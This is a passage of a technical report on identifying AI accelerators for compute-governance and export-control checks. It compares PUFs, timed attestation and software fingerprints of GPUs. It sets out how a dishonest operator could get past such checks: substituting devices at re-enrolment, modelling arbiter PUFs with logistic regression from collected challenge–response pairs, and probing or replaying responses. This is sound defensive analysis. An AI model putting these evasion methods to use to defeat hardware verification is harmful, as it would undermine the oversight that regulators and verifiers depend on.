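Stronger error-correcting codes can handle both kinds of error, but they need more cells and more helper data. Masoumian and colleagues' code for the 7 nm chip uses 992 cells and fails to recover a 128-bit key about once in a billion attempts at a 12% error rate. Bijnens and van der Leest report a similar failure rate for Synopsys's product even at a 25% error rate.

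Compensation removes the cause of an error before the error-correcting code has to handle it. Examples include comparing paired oscillators, adjusting the voltage ramp and storing inverse values. Each works only against the kind of change its designer anticipated. Ageing a chip on purpose before enrolment, as in NVIDIA's patent, uses up the fast early drift. The *ASCH-PUF* results support this, since the share of cells to discard grew more slowly when enrolment came after some ageing.

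A manufacturer would probably combine several of these methods. Selecting lopsided cells and storing their inverse values would keep the error rate low, and an error-correcting code could handle the worst case that remains. The chip could also report how many errors it corrected at each start, so that the operator would see the count rising months before the key became unrecoverable.

*Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* proposes using the extra errors that ageing causes as evidence that a chip sold as new has been used. A buyer with an enrolment record could test a supposedly unused GPU the same way, although storing inverse values would hide or reverse the signs of age.

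### Re-enrolment and substitution

If a PUF has drifted too far, the manufacturer can measure it again and replace the old record. This resets the error rate and corrects for every kind of change at once. It also gives a dishonest operator an opportunity to substitute another device:

1. The operator reports that GPU 4,711 no longer passes and blames its age.
2. The operator connects a different GPU of the same model.
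3. The manufacturer enrols that GPU's response under the old identity.
4. The verifier now accepts the replacement, and the original GPU can go anywhere.

Every later check would pass, because the new record describes the GPU that responds. The excuse is also believable, since PUFs drift.

One defence is to re-enrol the GPU while its old key still works. The GPU signs its new public key with its old private key, which links the two identities. This doesn't help if the operator has already extracted the old key, because the operator can use it to approve any device.

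Another defence is to compare the new response with the old one. A badly aged chip might differ from its recorded response at 20% of positions, but an unrelated chip would differ at nearly half (46.8% on average in the Arduino test). A verifier could therefore recognise a chip that has drifted too far for its error-correcting code to correct. However, someone would have to keep the original response, and the chip would have to reveal its new one. A thief who obtained either could use it to reconstruct the key.

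If the old key is gone and nobody has kept the response, no cryptographic evidence connects the GPU to its former identity. The safest course is to treat it as a new device and retire the old record, but someone must then explain where the old GPU went. For an export-control authority, that could require an inspection.

### False alarms in a fleet

Small failure rates matter when a verifier checks many devices. If an operator has 100,000 accelerators and a verifier checks each one hourly with a fresh reading of its PUF, the verifier makes 2.4 million checks a day. If one check in a million wrongly fails, there will be 2.4 false alarms a day, compared with one about every 417 days if the rate is one in a billion.

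The difference determines whether anyone can take an alarm seriously. If the operator swaps one GPU a year, the first system produces about 876 false alarms for each real one. The second produces about one false alarm, so roughly half of its alarms are real.

These figures assume that failures are spread evenly. In practice, one badly aged GPU could fail every hour and produce 24 alarms a day. Repeating the check would remove most alarms caused by noise, but not those from such a GPU. An accelerator with an SRAM PUF would normally read the PUF only at start-up, to rebuild its key, and then use that key for the hourly checks. If each GPU restarts once a week, a failure rate of one in a million means one failed start across the fleet about every 70 days.

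The table below shows that, for a 256-bit response, a higher limit on differing bits gives fewer false alarms but more false matches. It assumes that bits and errors are independent, that the right chip has a 15% error rate, and that a different chip differs at 46.8% of positions.

| Differing bits allowed | False alarms among 100,000 chips checked hourly | Chance that a random other chip passes |
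|---|---|---|
| 56 | About 3,100 a day | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 64 | About 25 a day | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 72 | One in 17 days | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 80 | One in 67 years | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

At a limit of 80, a random substitute would pass only about once in 3.4 million attempts. But an operator who can read the responses can look for a spare GPU that closely matches an enrolled one. With 1,000 spare GPUs and 100,000 enrolled ones, there are 100 million possible pairs, and about 29 of them would be similar enough to pass. At a limit of 72, the expected number is less than 0.1.

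A longer response makes the limit much easier to choose. With 512 bits and a limit of 144 differing bits, the right chip would fail about once in 10¹⁴ checks, and a random other chip would pass with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The extra 256 bits would take only 32 more bytes of SRAM. But heat and ageing can affect many cells at once, so a manufacturer would need to measure failure rates on aged accelerators before promising a verifier rates close to these.

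## Answering a fresh challenge with a PUF

A strong PUF can identify a chip without a key. The verifier sends a challenge it has never used before, and the chip returns the response its circuit produces. Because the verifier can tolerate some wrong bits, the chip doesn't have to derive exactly the same key every time.

### The protocol and its table

Shakiba-Herfeh, Chorti and Poor (2020), in *Physical Layer Security*, divide this kind of authentication into an enrolment stage and a later release stage. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

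1. At enrolment, the verifier applies many random challenges to the PUF and stores each one with its response in a secret table.
2. To check the chip later, the verifier picks an unused row and sends its challenge.
3. The chip applies the challenge to the PUF and returns the response.
4. The verifier counts the bits that differ from the table and accepts the chip if the number is within a set limit.
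5. The verifier deletes the row.

The last step is necessary because the operator could record a response and replay it if the verifier repeated the challenge. An unused challenge therefore serves the same purpose as the nonce in a signature protocol.

The table needs little storage. Suppose each row holds a 64-bit challenge and 256 response bits, one for each of the 256 challenges that the chip derives from it. A row then takes 40 bytes. Hourly checks for five years use 43,800 rows, which is 1.75 MB for one accelerator and 175 GB for a fleet of 100,000. At a million responses per second, the factory could fill one accelerator's table in about 11 seconds.

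Secrecy is a bigger problem than storage. A thief who copies the table can impersonate the chip until the rows run out. Each verifier also needs its own secret rows, and someone has to measure more when they are used up, whereas with signatures any number of verifiers can rely on one public certificate.

Instead of a table, the verifier can store a mathematical model that predicts the response to any challenge. For some PUFs, the model takes up only a few hundred bytes. But if the verifier can build such a model, an attacker may be able to build one too.

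### Why an arbiter PUF is predictable

In an arbiter PUF, two signals race through a row of stages, and each challenge bit decides whether they swap paths at one stage. The standard description, the additive delay model, assumes that each signal's total delay is the sum of its delays in the individual stages.

Let *c*ᵢ be +1 if the signals go straight through stage *i* and −1 if they swap. Let *D*ᵢ be the difference between the delays of the upper and lower signals after that stage. Going straight adds a small difference *s*ᵢ that depends on the silicon. Swapping reverses the existing difference and adds another small one, *t*ᵢ. Both cases fit in one equation:

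*D*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ*D*ᵢ₋₁ + (*s*ᵢ + *t*ᵢ)/2 + *c*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ)/2

Applying this to all *k* stages in turn gives

*D*ₖ = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ + *w*ₖ₊₁

where *x*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ × *c*ᵢ₊₁ × … × *c*ₖ. Each weight *w* is a fixed combination of the delays on that particular chip. Each *x*ᵢ is +1 if the signals swap an even number of times from stage *i* onward, and −1 if they swap an odd number of times. The arbiter reports only whether *D*ₖ is positive or negative.

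A three-stage circuit might have weights of 2, −5, 3 and 1 picoseconds. If the signals swap only at the second stage, then *x*₁ = −1, *x*₂ = −1 and *x*₃ = 1, so the difference is −2 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 7 picoseconds. If they also swap at the third stage, all three *x* values change sign and the difference is 2 − 5 − 3 + 1 = −5 picoseconds. The response changes because the difference is now negative.

A linear threshold function adds up weighted inputs and outputs 1 or 0 depending on which side of a threshold the total falls. The weights define a flat boundary that separates the challenges that give 1 from those that give 0. Anyone who knows the challenge can calculate the *x* values, so in a 64-stage PUF only the 65 weights are unknown, even though there are 2⁶⁴ possible challenges.

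An attacker can estimate the weights with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. A program starts with random weights, predicts the responses in recorded examples, adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, and repeats this until the predictions stop improving.

Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, found that the number of challenge–response pairs this takes is roughly

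*N* ≈ 0.5 × (*k* + 1) / *ε*

where *ε* is the share of new responses that the model gets wrong. For 64 stages and a 5% error rate, the formula gives 650 pairs. In their simulations, 640 pairs were enough, and the program needed a hundredth of a second to learn from them.

For an accelerator with this PUF, three checks of 256 bits each would reveal enough challenge-response pairs to train a model of the PUF. That model would get about 13 bits wrong in each later response. A verifier that allows 64 differing bits, as in the earlier example, would accept its responses practically every time.

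### From one arbiter to nine

Designers responded by making the function less linear. An XOR arbiter PUF, introduced in 2007, applies the same challenge to several arbiter circuits and combines their output bits with XOR. A feed-forward PUF uses the result of a race partway along the row to set a later switch.

Rührmair and colleagues modelled both XOR and feed-forward designs. Logistic regression also worked on the XOR designs, though it sometimes got stuck on a poor solution and had to restart with new random weights. Training a model of a design with six arbiters of 64 stages each took 31 hours on one processor core. For the feed-forward designs, they used an evolutionary method that generates many sets of candidate delays, keeps the ones that predict best and varies them again.

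Those experiments used simulated PUFs. For a follow-up, *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*, Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues collected four million pairs from FPGAs and custom 45 nm chips, and the results were close to the simulations. They could not model six combined arbiters with the 200,000 pairs they had from each PUF, but estimated that about 700,000 would be enough. *A New Security Boundary of Component Differentially Challenged XOR PUFs* (2022) extended the attack to larger designs with far more data.

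| PUF | Pairs used | Accuracy on new challenges | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arbiter, 64 stages | 2,555 | 99% | Rührmair and colleagues, simulated |
| One arbiter, 64 stages | 6,500 | Over 99% | Rührmair and colleagues, real chips |
| Four arbiters, 64 stages | 12,000 | 99% | Rührmair and colleagues, simulated |
| Five arbiters, 64 stages | 78,000 | Over 99% | Rührmair and colleagues, real chips |
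| Six arbiters, 64 stages | 200,000 | 99% | Rührmair and colleagues, simulated |
| Feed-forward, 64 stages, eight loops | 50,000 | 99.5% in the best of 40 runs | Rührmair and colleagues, simulated |
| Seven arbiters | 10 million | 98% | *A New Security Boundary* |
| Eight arbiters | 40 million | 96% | *A New Security Boundary* |
| Nine arbiters | 100 million | Failed after 48 hours | *A New Security Boundary* |

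The learning method that failed with nine arbiters used only the response bits. In 2015 Becker showed that an attacker can learn more by repeating each challenge. If the response sometimes changes, at least one of the races was probably very close. The attacker can use this information about individual arbiters to model them one at a time.

This attack would get little information from a very stable PUF. But *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (2023) describes one that gets similar information without relying on noise. The attacker picks a challenge, tries many slightly different ones and counts how often the response flips. Frequent flips mean the original challenge was close to the boundary between 0 and 1. The attack also worked on XOR PUFs in a real FPGA.

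Newer designs have also been broken. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Interpose PUF, which feeds the output of one XOR PUF into the challenge of another, was introduced in 2018 and broken by a modelling attack in 2020. A mixed feed-forward design from 2020 was broken in 2024. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) concludes that designers must evaluate resistance to modelling directly and cannot infer it from the number of possible challenges.

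Fei and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on any particular learning program. It takes all the possible PUFs that would have produced the observed pairs and estimates how many would give the same response to a new challenge. If nearly all would, an attacker could in principle predict that response. Fei and colleagues apply the test to several broken designs and to the Configurable Tristate PUF, which they describe as currently secure. The resulting bound on predictability is more informative than a list of failed attacks, but it still relies on a correct mathematical description of the circuit.

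No strong PUF made from ordinary circuits has yet earned lasting confidence. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (Sayadi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls building a PUF that nobody can model an open problem, although its own scheme needs one.

### Adding noise, hiding responses and rationing them

Each arbiter that designers add also adds noise. If every arbiter has an independent error rate of 5%, the XOR of *n* of them is wrong with probability (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/2, which is 23% for six arbiters and 31% for nine. The verifier must then accept responses with many wrong bits, so an attacker's model doesn't have to be very accurate either.

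Longer rows of stages are a better option, because they make modelling harder with little effect on noise. Rührmair and colleagues estimate that going from 64 to 128 stages in a six-arbiter design multiplies the expected number of restarts by about 60 for the same amount of data. Another option is to give each arbiter a different challenge. *A New Security Boundary* reports that modelling five 128-bit arbiters arranged this way took 40 million pairs.

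A controlled PUF restricts its interface by hashing each response on the chip before releasing it, so an outsider never sees the bits needed to build a model. The chip must first correct every error in the response, which requires the helper data that challenge–response authentication was supposed to avoid. Rührmair and colleagues accept that hashing stops an attacker who stays outside the chip. An attacker who can probe the digital signals between the PUF and the hashing circuit can still collect raw challenge–response pairs, which is easier than measuring the tiny delays themselves.

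Lockdown protocols limit how many pairs anyone can collect by having the chip release a response only after the verifier proves that it already knows part of the enrolled data. The protection depends on how often the verifier checks, because each check exposes more pairs. Hourly 256-bit checks over five years would expose 11.2 million pairs, more than the 10 million used to model seven arbiters. Weekly checks would expose about 67,000, slightly fewer than the 78,000 used for five arbiters on real chips.

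Rationing works well against an eavesdropper, but an accelerator's operator also has the chip and may be able to bypass the lock with the same probing that defeats a controlled PUF. An SRAM PUF that derives a key has an advantage against this threat because it leaves nothing for a model to predict, although probing could still expose the key.

### Timing a checksum that depends on the PUF

A correct response identifies the PUF but provides no information about the software on the device. Timed attestation is meant to check both together.

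It builds on software attestation, in which the verifier sends a random number and the device calculates a checksum over its own memory, reading addresses in an order that depends on that number. Malware can try to hide by substituting the original contents whenever the checksum reads an altered address, but this takes extra time. The verifier therefore checks both the result and how long it took. A faster computer elsewhere could defeat this check by doing the calculation for the infected device.

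Sadeghi, Schulz and Wachsmann (2011), in *Lightweight Remote Attestation using Physical Functions*, proposed tying the checksum to one device by using its PUF in every round:

1. The device applies the current checksum to the PUF as a challenge.
2. It uses the response to choose the next memory address.
3. It adds the contents of that address to the checksum and starts the next round.

Nobody can collect the responses in advance, because each challenge depends on the previous round. A faster computer would have to send every challenge to the genuine device and wait for the response. If the device's external connections are much slower than the internal path between its processor and PUF, the delays add up and the answer arrives late.

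The verifier has to predict all these responses as well. Sadeghi and colleagues discuss several ways to do this:

- The manufacturer builds a secret model of the PUF and then permanently disables the interface it used to do so.
- The verifier records complete attestation runs before deployment. Checking is then very fast, but the device can't update its software, because an update changes the checksum.
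- The verifier records small groups of PUF responses and uses one group per attestation. This allows updates, but each group works only once.
- After a successful attestation, the device sends a new group over an encrypted connection, which doubles its work.

The proposal assumes that any attempt to physically reach the PUF permanently changes it. Ordinary silicon PUFs do not guarantee this, as researchers showed when they cloned an SRAM PUF with a focused ion beam.

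*PUFatt* (Kong, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2014) turned the idea into a design for a processor. Its PUF uses two of the processor's arithmetic units. Both add the same numbers at the same time, and a small circuit records which unit finished each bit of the sum first. The processor needs little extra hardware, and two new instructions switch the PUF on and off. An attacker can't hide extra work by speeding up the processor's clock, because the PUF then produces wrong responses.

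The verifier predicts the responses using a table of the delays in the PUF's gates. The manufacturer reads out these delays once and then disables the interface, for example with a fuse. Anyone who obtained the table could emulate the PUF.

The experimental evidence is limited and comes mostly from simulated 45 nm chips. Responses from different simulated chips differed at 36% of positions, and repeated readings from one chip differed at 11%. Kong and colleagues also built a 16-bit version on two FPGA boards. The raw responses of the two boards differed by 18.8%, but readings from a single board differed by 18.6%, so the raw bits barely distinguished the boards. Combining bits with XOR raised the difference between boards to 41.3%.

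The XOR step is also the defence against modelling. Each output bit combines eight PUF bits, which Kong and colleagues considered enough to make the known attacks infeasible. The later successful attack on eight combined arbiters weakens that argument, but it doesn't prove that the same attack would work on this different circuit.

PUFatt was designed for small embedded devices with slow connections. A data-centre GPU's connections are very fast, so an accelerator version would have to rely on the delay of each exchange. A message over PCIe, the usual link between a GPU and its host, takes about 500 nanoseconds. Over a million rounds, this delay adds at least half a second, which a verifier could easily detect if the honest running time varied by only a few milliseconds.

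### Timing a GPU without a PUF

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) showed that timed attestation can work without a PUF on a data-centre GPU, NVIDIA's A100. The verifier is a program in an SGX enclave on the host's Intel CPU, and a remote user first attests the enclave.

The enclave loads a checksum program onto the GPU and sends it random challenges. The program calculates a checksum of its own code while using all 108 of the GPU's processor clusters and every available register, which leaves no spare capacity for malware. If the correct checksum arrives in time, the enclave and the GPU agree on an encryption key and the user's program can start.

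To get the timing tight enough, Ivanov and colleagues worked out the A100's undocumented instruction format and wrote the checksum loop directly in machine code. It ran in 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009. They set the limit at 0.4964 seconds, which would wrongly reject about 0.5% of honest runs. After they added one idle instruction to the loop, the fastest time was 0.4966 seconds, just over the limit.

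This precise result came from a simplified version. The full design also rewrites some of its own instructions as it runs, which prevents an attacker from running altered code while calculating the checksum over a clean copy. The self-rewriting program used only 75% of the GPU's peak capacity, and Ivanov and colleagues report no test of it with an added instruction. The CPU took between 8 and 39 minutes to verify a variant that restored full use of the GPU.

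SAGE does not depend on a secret in the hardware, so an attacker has no key to extract. But it doesn't identify an individual GPU, because any A100 with the same configuration can give the right answer in the right time. Ivanov and colleagues rejected PUFs even as a source of random numbers, because existing methods for GPUs require a reset or depend on settings that an attacker controls, such as the supply voltage.

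| | PUFatt | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Where the verifier is | Can be remote | In an enclave on the same machine |
| What it must know | The software and the PUF's gate delays | The software and the exact GPU configuration |
| Attacker | Controls the software and network; changing the hardware alters the PUF | Controls the software; cannot change the hardware |
| Critical assumption | Nobody can model the PUF, and external connections are slow | Nobody can write a faster checksum program |
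| Identifies one device | Yes, if the PUF works as intended | No |

SAGE's assumptions suit a cloud customer who trusts the provider's hardware and worries about malware. An export-control authority checking on a smuggler can't rely on them, because the smuggler can change the hardware and misreport its configuration.

### PUFs made with light

NEUROPULS, a European Union research project that began in January 2023, set out to build a PUF into an AI accelerator for small devices outside data centres. The accelerator is neuromorphic, meaning its design loosely imitates networks of nerve cells, and photonic, meaning it computes with light.

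*Security layers and related services within the Horizon Europe NEUROPULS project* (Pavanello, Marchand et al., 2023) describes the planned PUF. An electronic chip encodes the challenge in a laser beam, and a photonic chip splits the beam among many tiny channels and mixes it again. Some parts hold the light briefly, so earlier bits of the challenge affect later ones. Sensors convert the result back into electrical signals. The response lasts less than 100 nanoseconds, which gives an attacker little time to capture it.

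The electronic chip has its own SRAM PUF, and its amplifiers and wiring also affect the photonic response. Pavanello and colleagues expect a combined response from both chips to show whether somebody has replaced either one. This would cover more of the accelerator than a PUF on a single die.

For authentication, the project chose a protocol in which the verifier stores only one challenge–response pair at a time. The device calculates its next challenge from the current response *r*, measures the new response *r*′, and sends *r* ⊕ *r*′ with an authentication code keyed with *r*. The verifier recovers *r*′ and stores it for next time. The verifier therefore doesn't need a large table of pairs, and the device never sends a response in the clear.

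It also makes the PUF less important than it seems. The verifier has no independent record of what *r*′ should be, so an attacker who learns the current *r* can choose any value for *r*′ and take over the device's identity without a PUF.

The project also plans a timed attestation like that of Sadeghi and colleagues, in which the photonic PUF would generate at least 5 gigabits per second so that it never slows the checksum.

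Most of this was still a plan in 2023. Pavanello and colleagues report results only for an earlier PUF, which was made from an array of microscopic rings and worked at 25 gigabits per second. Its responses differed between devices by close to the ideal 50% and scored well on standard tests of randomness. Pavanello and colleagues do not make clear how much of this they measured on physical chips and how much they simulated.

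Good statistics are also weak evidence that a PUF resists modelling, since several electronic PUFs passed similar tests before attackers learned to predict them. Pavanello and colleagues expect photonic PUFs to resist better because many more physical variables affect each response, and they planned to test this. However, their attestation protocol requires the verifier to have an accurate model of the PUF, so the project needs a PUF that its manufacturer can model but an attacker with the finished device cannot.

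## Fingerprints measured on existing GPUs

A PUF built into a manufacturer's next accelerator can't identify the GPUs already in data centres. A verifier that doesn't trust those GPUs' stored keys could instead look for a GPU fingerprint, a device-specific pattern that software can measure without a dedicated PUF circuit. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) reviews 37 designs that use only software to turn existing hardware into a PUF. Most use memory and only one uses a GPU, but other researchers have fingerprinted GPUs without calling the result a PUF.

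A fingerprint has to meet four requirements before a remote verifier can rely on it:

- It must be unique across a fleet, so that an operator with thousands of spare GPUs can't find one that passes for another.
- It must stay stable for months or years, through restarts, heat and ageing.
- It must be unpredictable, so that nobody can work out the answer to a new challenge without the GPU.
- It must require live computation, so that a recording of an earlier answer fails.

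### Leftover values in memory

In the earliest experiment, *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015) looked for an SRAM PUF in NVIDIA's GTX 295, a gaming card with two GPUs. Each GPU has 30 processors, each with 16 KB of SRAM. A few lines of code copied the SRAM's contents into the GPU's main memory before any program had overwritten them, and the host computer then read the copy. This recovered all but 24 bytes of each processor's SRAM, or 490,800 bytes per GPU.

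Van Aubel and colleagues repeated the measurement on 17 GPUs. Readings from different GPUs differed in 40–60% of bits, while repeated readings from the same GPU differed in about 5%. The 5% figure was measured on the 30 memory blocks of one device. These are good results for a weak PUF, and with so much memory a verifier could easily tell the GPUs apart.

The method stopped working when the team installed a newer NVIDIA driver, which appeared to clear much of the SRAM. They also couldn't read the start-up pattern on a newer NVIDIA card or on cards from ATI, which AMD had bought. Manufacturers have good reason to clear this memory, because leftover values can leak one program's data to another. A fingerprint that depends on undocumented behaviour can therefore disappear with a routine update. Even on the GTX 295, anyone with administrator access could read the pattern and use it to impersonate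 the machine.

### Errors and small differences in speed

Later methods measure how a GPU behaves while it runs. *A Hardware Fingerprint Using GPU Core Frequency Variations* (Li, Fu and Luo, 2015) proposed measuring the speed of 128 cores and taking two bits from each to form a 256-bit fingerprint. This method would need a timing circuit in every core, so it can't be used on existing GPUs.

*G-PUF* (Forlin, Husemann and colleagues, 2020) describes a software PUF that needs no new circuits and uses the pattern of errors a GPU makes. According to Li and Merchant, it runs the GPU's clock too fast during matrix multiplication, so some calculations don't finish in time. *G-PUF* reports a reliability of 90.09%, meaning about a tenth of the bits change between readings, and a uniformity of 55.61%. Uniformity is normally the share of 1s in a response, so it doesn't measure how much two GPUs differ.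 The survey lists the same 55.61% as the distance between devices, which appears to be a mistake.

There is much more evidence about DrawnApart, a method that lets a website recognise a visitor's GPU. In *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022), the web page has the GPU draw a set of points. Most points need almost no work, but one needs a slow calculation. The GPU tends to send the same point to the same execution unit each time, so the total drawing time depends mainly on that unit's speed. Repeating this with different slow points gives a list of times, and a machine-learning program trained on such lists matches each one to a device.

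In the laboratory, the team tested 88 devices of nine types. The program was most accurate on a set of ten identical PCs with NVIDIA GTX 1650 cards, where it identified the correct PC 95.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy on the other types ranged from 37% to 93% with the best settings for each.

The team also checked that the signal came from the chip. They swapped the hard drives of two PCs, and the program still identified each PC by its processor. When they swapped the processors, which had built-in GPUs, the identification moved with the processors.

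Accuracy was much lower outside the laboratory. Laor and colleagues collected data from 2,550 volunteers' devices over seven months. Given ten earlier collections from each of about 2,000 devices, the program matched a new collection to the right device 9.2% of the time, more than 180 times the rate expected from guessing. A verifier checking an H200 would have better conditions, since it could run its own program for longer and require the GPU to stop other work. The experiment still shows that high accuracy among ten devices is weak evidence of high accuracy among thousands.

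The poster *LockedApart* (Laor and Oren, 2025) presented a faster version that uses WebGPU, a newer interface that lets websites run general calculations on a GPU. The 2026 journal version of *DRAWNAPART* also presents the method as a way to detect spoofed devices.

### Racing to a shared counter

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting* (Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz, 2025) used atomic operations, which read and change a value in one indivisible step, to fingerprint GPUs. If many threads (parallel strands of a program) try to add 1 to the same counter at once, the GPU handles them one at a time and each thread gets a different number. The numbers show the order in which the threads reached the counter, and that order varies between GPUs.

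Tee and Happel adapted this method for checking the location of data-centre GPUs. To prevent replay, they made the race depend on a seed, a number that the verifier chooses. Their program runs on all the GPU's streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the clusters of cores that share its work:

1. The verifier sends a new seed, and the GPU runs a warm-up routine.
2. The seed starts a pseudorandom number generator, which produces a random-looking sequence that anyone with the same seed can repeat.
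3. In each round, this sequence selects one thread in each SM and a short delay for it.
4. After the delay, the thread adds 1 to the shared counter and records the number it gets.
5. The program synchronises the SMs at regular intervals, which disturbs the race further.
6. After the last round, it joins the numbers from all the SMs to make the fingerprint.

The seed works like a challenge to a strong PUF, so someone has to run the program with many seeds at enrolment, and the verifier uses each seed only once.

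Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 NVIDIA H200s rented through the marketplace vast.ai. They ran each of two seeds ten times on every GPU, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They compared fingerprints without machine learning, by summing the absolute differences between two fingerprints at each position.

For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the enrolment record and the other two as later checks. In 98.8% of checks (95% confidence interval 97.3–99.5%), the closest enrolled fingerprint came from the right GPU. Most of a GPU's fingerprints were similar, but occasionally one was very different. Running the program twice and using the better match raised the accuracy to 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5–100%). In a separate test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

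This is the best evidence so far that current data-centre GPUs of the same model have distinguishable fingerprints. However, Tee and Happel developed the program by trial and error, without understanding in detail what inside the chip determines the outcome of the race. They also list several untested questions, including whether a fingerprint stays the same after a power cycle, a temperature change or a move to another data centre.

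### Maps of cache latency

The distance between each SM and the memory it uses probably influences such a race. In *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) measured how long SMs took to read the L2 cache of the L40, a data-centre GPU. Its 142 SMs share this 96 MB cache, a fast memory on the die. A read took between 222 and 339 clock cycles, depending on which SM made it and which part of the cache held the data, although programmers usually assume that every SM can read the cache equally quickly.

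To avoid interference, the program let only one SM read at a time. Repeated measurements typically varied by less than 0.01 cycles. The result is a map of the delay from each SM to each part of the cache.

Alpay and Başaran then measured a second L40. The average delays were almost the same, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but the maps had a correlation of only 0.63. After subtracting the averages, the differences between matching SMs had a standard deviation of 12.4 cycles. A simple classifier told the two GPUs apart every time.

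Each SM's average delay barely changed during an hour of full load, but the finer details did change. A program trained to recognise individual SMs on an idle L40 was right only 8.5% of the time under load, and 91.4% of the time after retraining. A verifier using these details would therefore have to enrol the GPU under the load expected at later checks.

The two L40s may differ because different SMs are disabled on each. The die has 144 SMs, of which the L40 uses 142, and the disabled ones can vary from chip to chip. If software numbers only the working SMs, each disabled SM shifts the numbers of all the SMs after it, so the maps of two chips with different disabled SMs don't line up. Alpay and Başaran suggest that both this and random manufacturing variation contribute.

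Their own data suggest that the disabled SMs matter more than random variation. The first L40's map has two nearly identical halves, and matching SMs in the two halves differ by only 0.99 cycles on average. If random variation could produce differences of around 12 cycles between two dies, it should also have produced large differences between the halves of one die.

There are only 10,296 ways to disable two of the 144 SMs on an L40's die, and far fewer if NVIDIA disables neighbouring SMs in pairs, so many cards in a fleet of 100,000 would share the same pattern. The remaining variation of about one cycle might still identify each die, since it is about 100 times the measurement noise. Testing this would require many L40s with the same SMs disabled.

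### Signals that identify only the model

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses similar maps to help cloud customers check what they have rented. Its program summarises the measurements and hashes the summary, together with the program's code and settings, to make a small certificate that a verifier can check without a GPU.

The stability result is stronger than the one for the L40s. An RTX 5090 ran at full load for six hours while the program made 358 maps, and each map had a correlation above 0.999 with the first. The evidence for individual identity is weaker, because the reported 100% accuracy comes from telling the RTX 5090 apart from an RTX PRO 6000, a different product with 188 SMs instead of 170 and a larger cache. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that this does not show that two GPUs of the same model differ, and they rely on earlier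 research for that claim.

Their measurements do identify the type of GPU. By reading from the main memory instead of the cache, the program showed how each product connects its SMs to memory:

| GPU | Pattern | Extra delay to the other half |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | One memory system for all 80 SMs | None |
| H200 | Two groups of 66 SMs | 31 cycles |
| B200 | Two dies with 74 SMs each | 30 cycles |

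A customer who paid for a B200 could use this to detect an older GPU. But the pattern comes from the design, so every B200 should have it, and it can't reveal that the operator has swapped one B200 for another.

Rounding errors also identify a GPU's model. A computer rounds the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. GPU models organise large calculations differently, which gives each model characteristic errors. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these errors as a signature for a class of GPU, but acknowledges that an operator could pass the work to another GPU of the same model.

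Monfared and colleagues combine this signature with a test of live computation. The verifier first has the GPU store a large block of random data in its own memory. At an unpredictable time, it sends a nonce, and the GPU has to calculate a hash that depends on the nonce and the stored data. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer's memory, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection and the answer arrives late. A correct answer in time is evidence that some suitable GPU is working now and has the data in its memory, but it doesn't show which individual GPU that is.

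### How the methods compare

| Method | Uniqueness | Stability | Unpredictability | Live computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up SRAM | Clear among 17 GPUs | Repeated restarts | No, the pattern is fixed | No |
| DrawnApart | 95.8% among ten PCs, 9.2% among about 2,000 devices | 24 days, with a slight decline in Chrome | No, the pattern is fixed | No |
| Seeded races | 98.8–100% among 24 H200s | Untested over time | Possibly; each seed gives a new answer | Yes, if nobody can simulate the race |
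| L2-latency maps | Two L40s | One hour | No, the map is fixed | No |
| Topology certificates | Tested only between different products | Six hours | No, the map is fixed | No |
| Rounding errors with a timed hash | Model only | The errors come from the design and software | The nonce is new, but any GPU of the model can answer | Yes |

None of these methods meets all four requirements. The seeded races come closest, but 24 GPUs form only 276 pairs, too few to establish uniqueness in a fleet. Even if no pair were similar enough to confuse, the true share of confusable pairs could be as high as about 1%. At that rate, an operator with 1,000 spare H200s could expect to find about ten that pass for any one missing GPU. The confidence intervals don't rule this out, because they mainly reflect repeated runs on the same few GPUs.

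A larger sample might give a much better result, since each fingerprint contains many measurements. Tee and Happel expect a larger fleet to need more runs at both enrolment and verification, which takes time. With eight runs per seed, enrolling enough seeds for five years of weekly checks would take about 1.7 hours per GPU, and enrolling enough for hourly checks would take almost 12 days.

The longest controlled test of stability lasted 24 days and used consumer PCs. Laor and colleagues restarted the browser on 21 identical machines every few hours and found that accuracy in Chrome declined slightly but stayed above chance throughout. Six hours of steady readings from an RTX 5090 rule out rapid drift, but they do not cover a GPU that has run hot for two years or that a technician has moved to a new board. Researchers have tested ageing far less thoroughly in accelerator fingerprints than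 in SRAM PUFs.

Unpredictability is harder to assess because an attack that nobody has tried yet might succeed. An operator who has the GPU can run the seeded race with any seed and collect almost 30,000 fingerprints a day as training data. The operator might also use latency maps, because the order in which SMs reach the counter probably depends partly on their distance from the part of the cache that holds it, and those distances can be measured. An H200 has only 132 SMs, so the operator might need only a fairly small set of delays, as in modelling an arbiter PUF.

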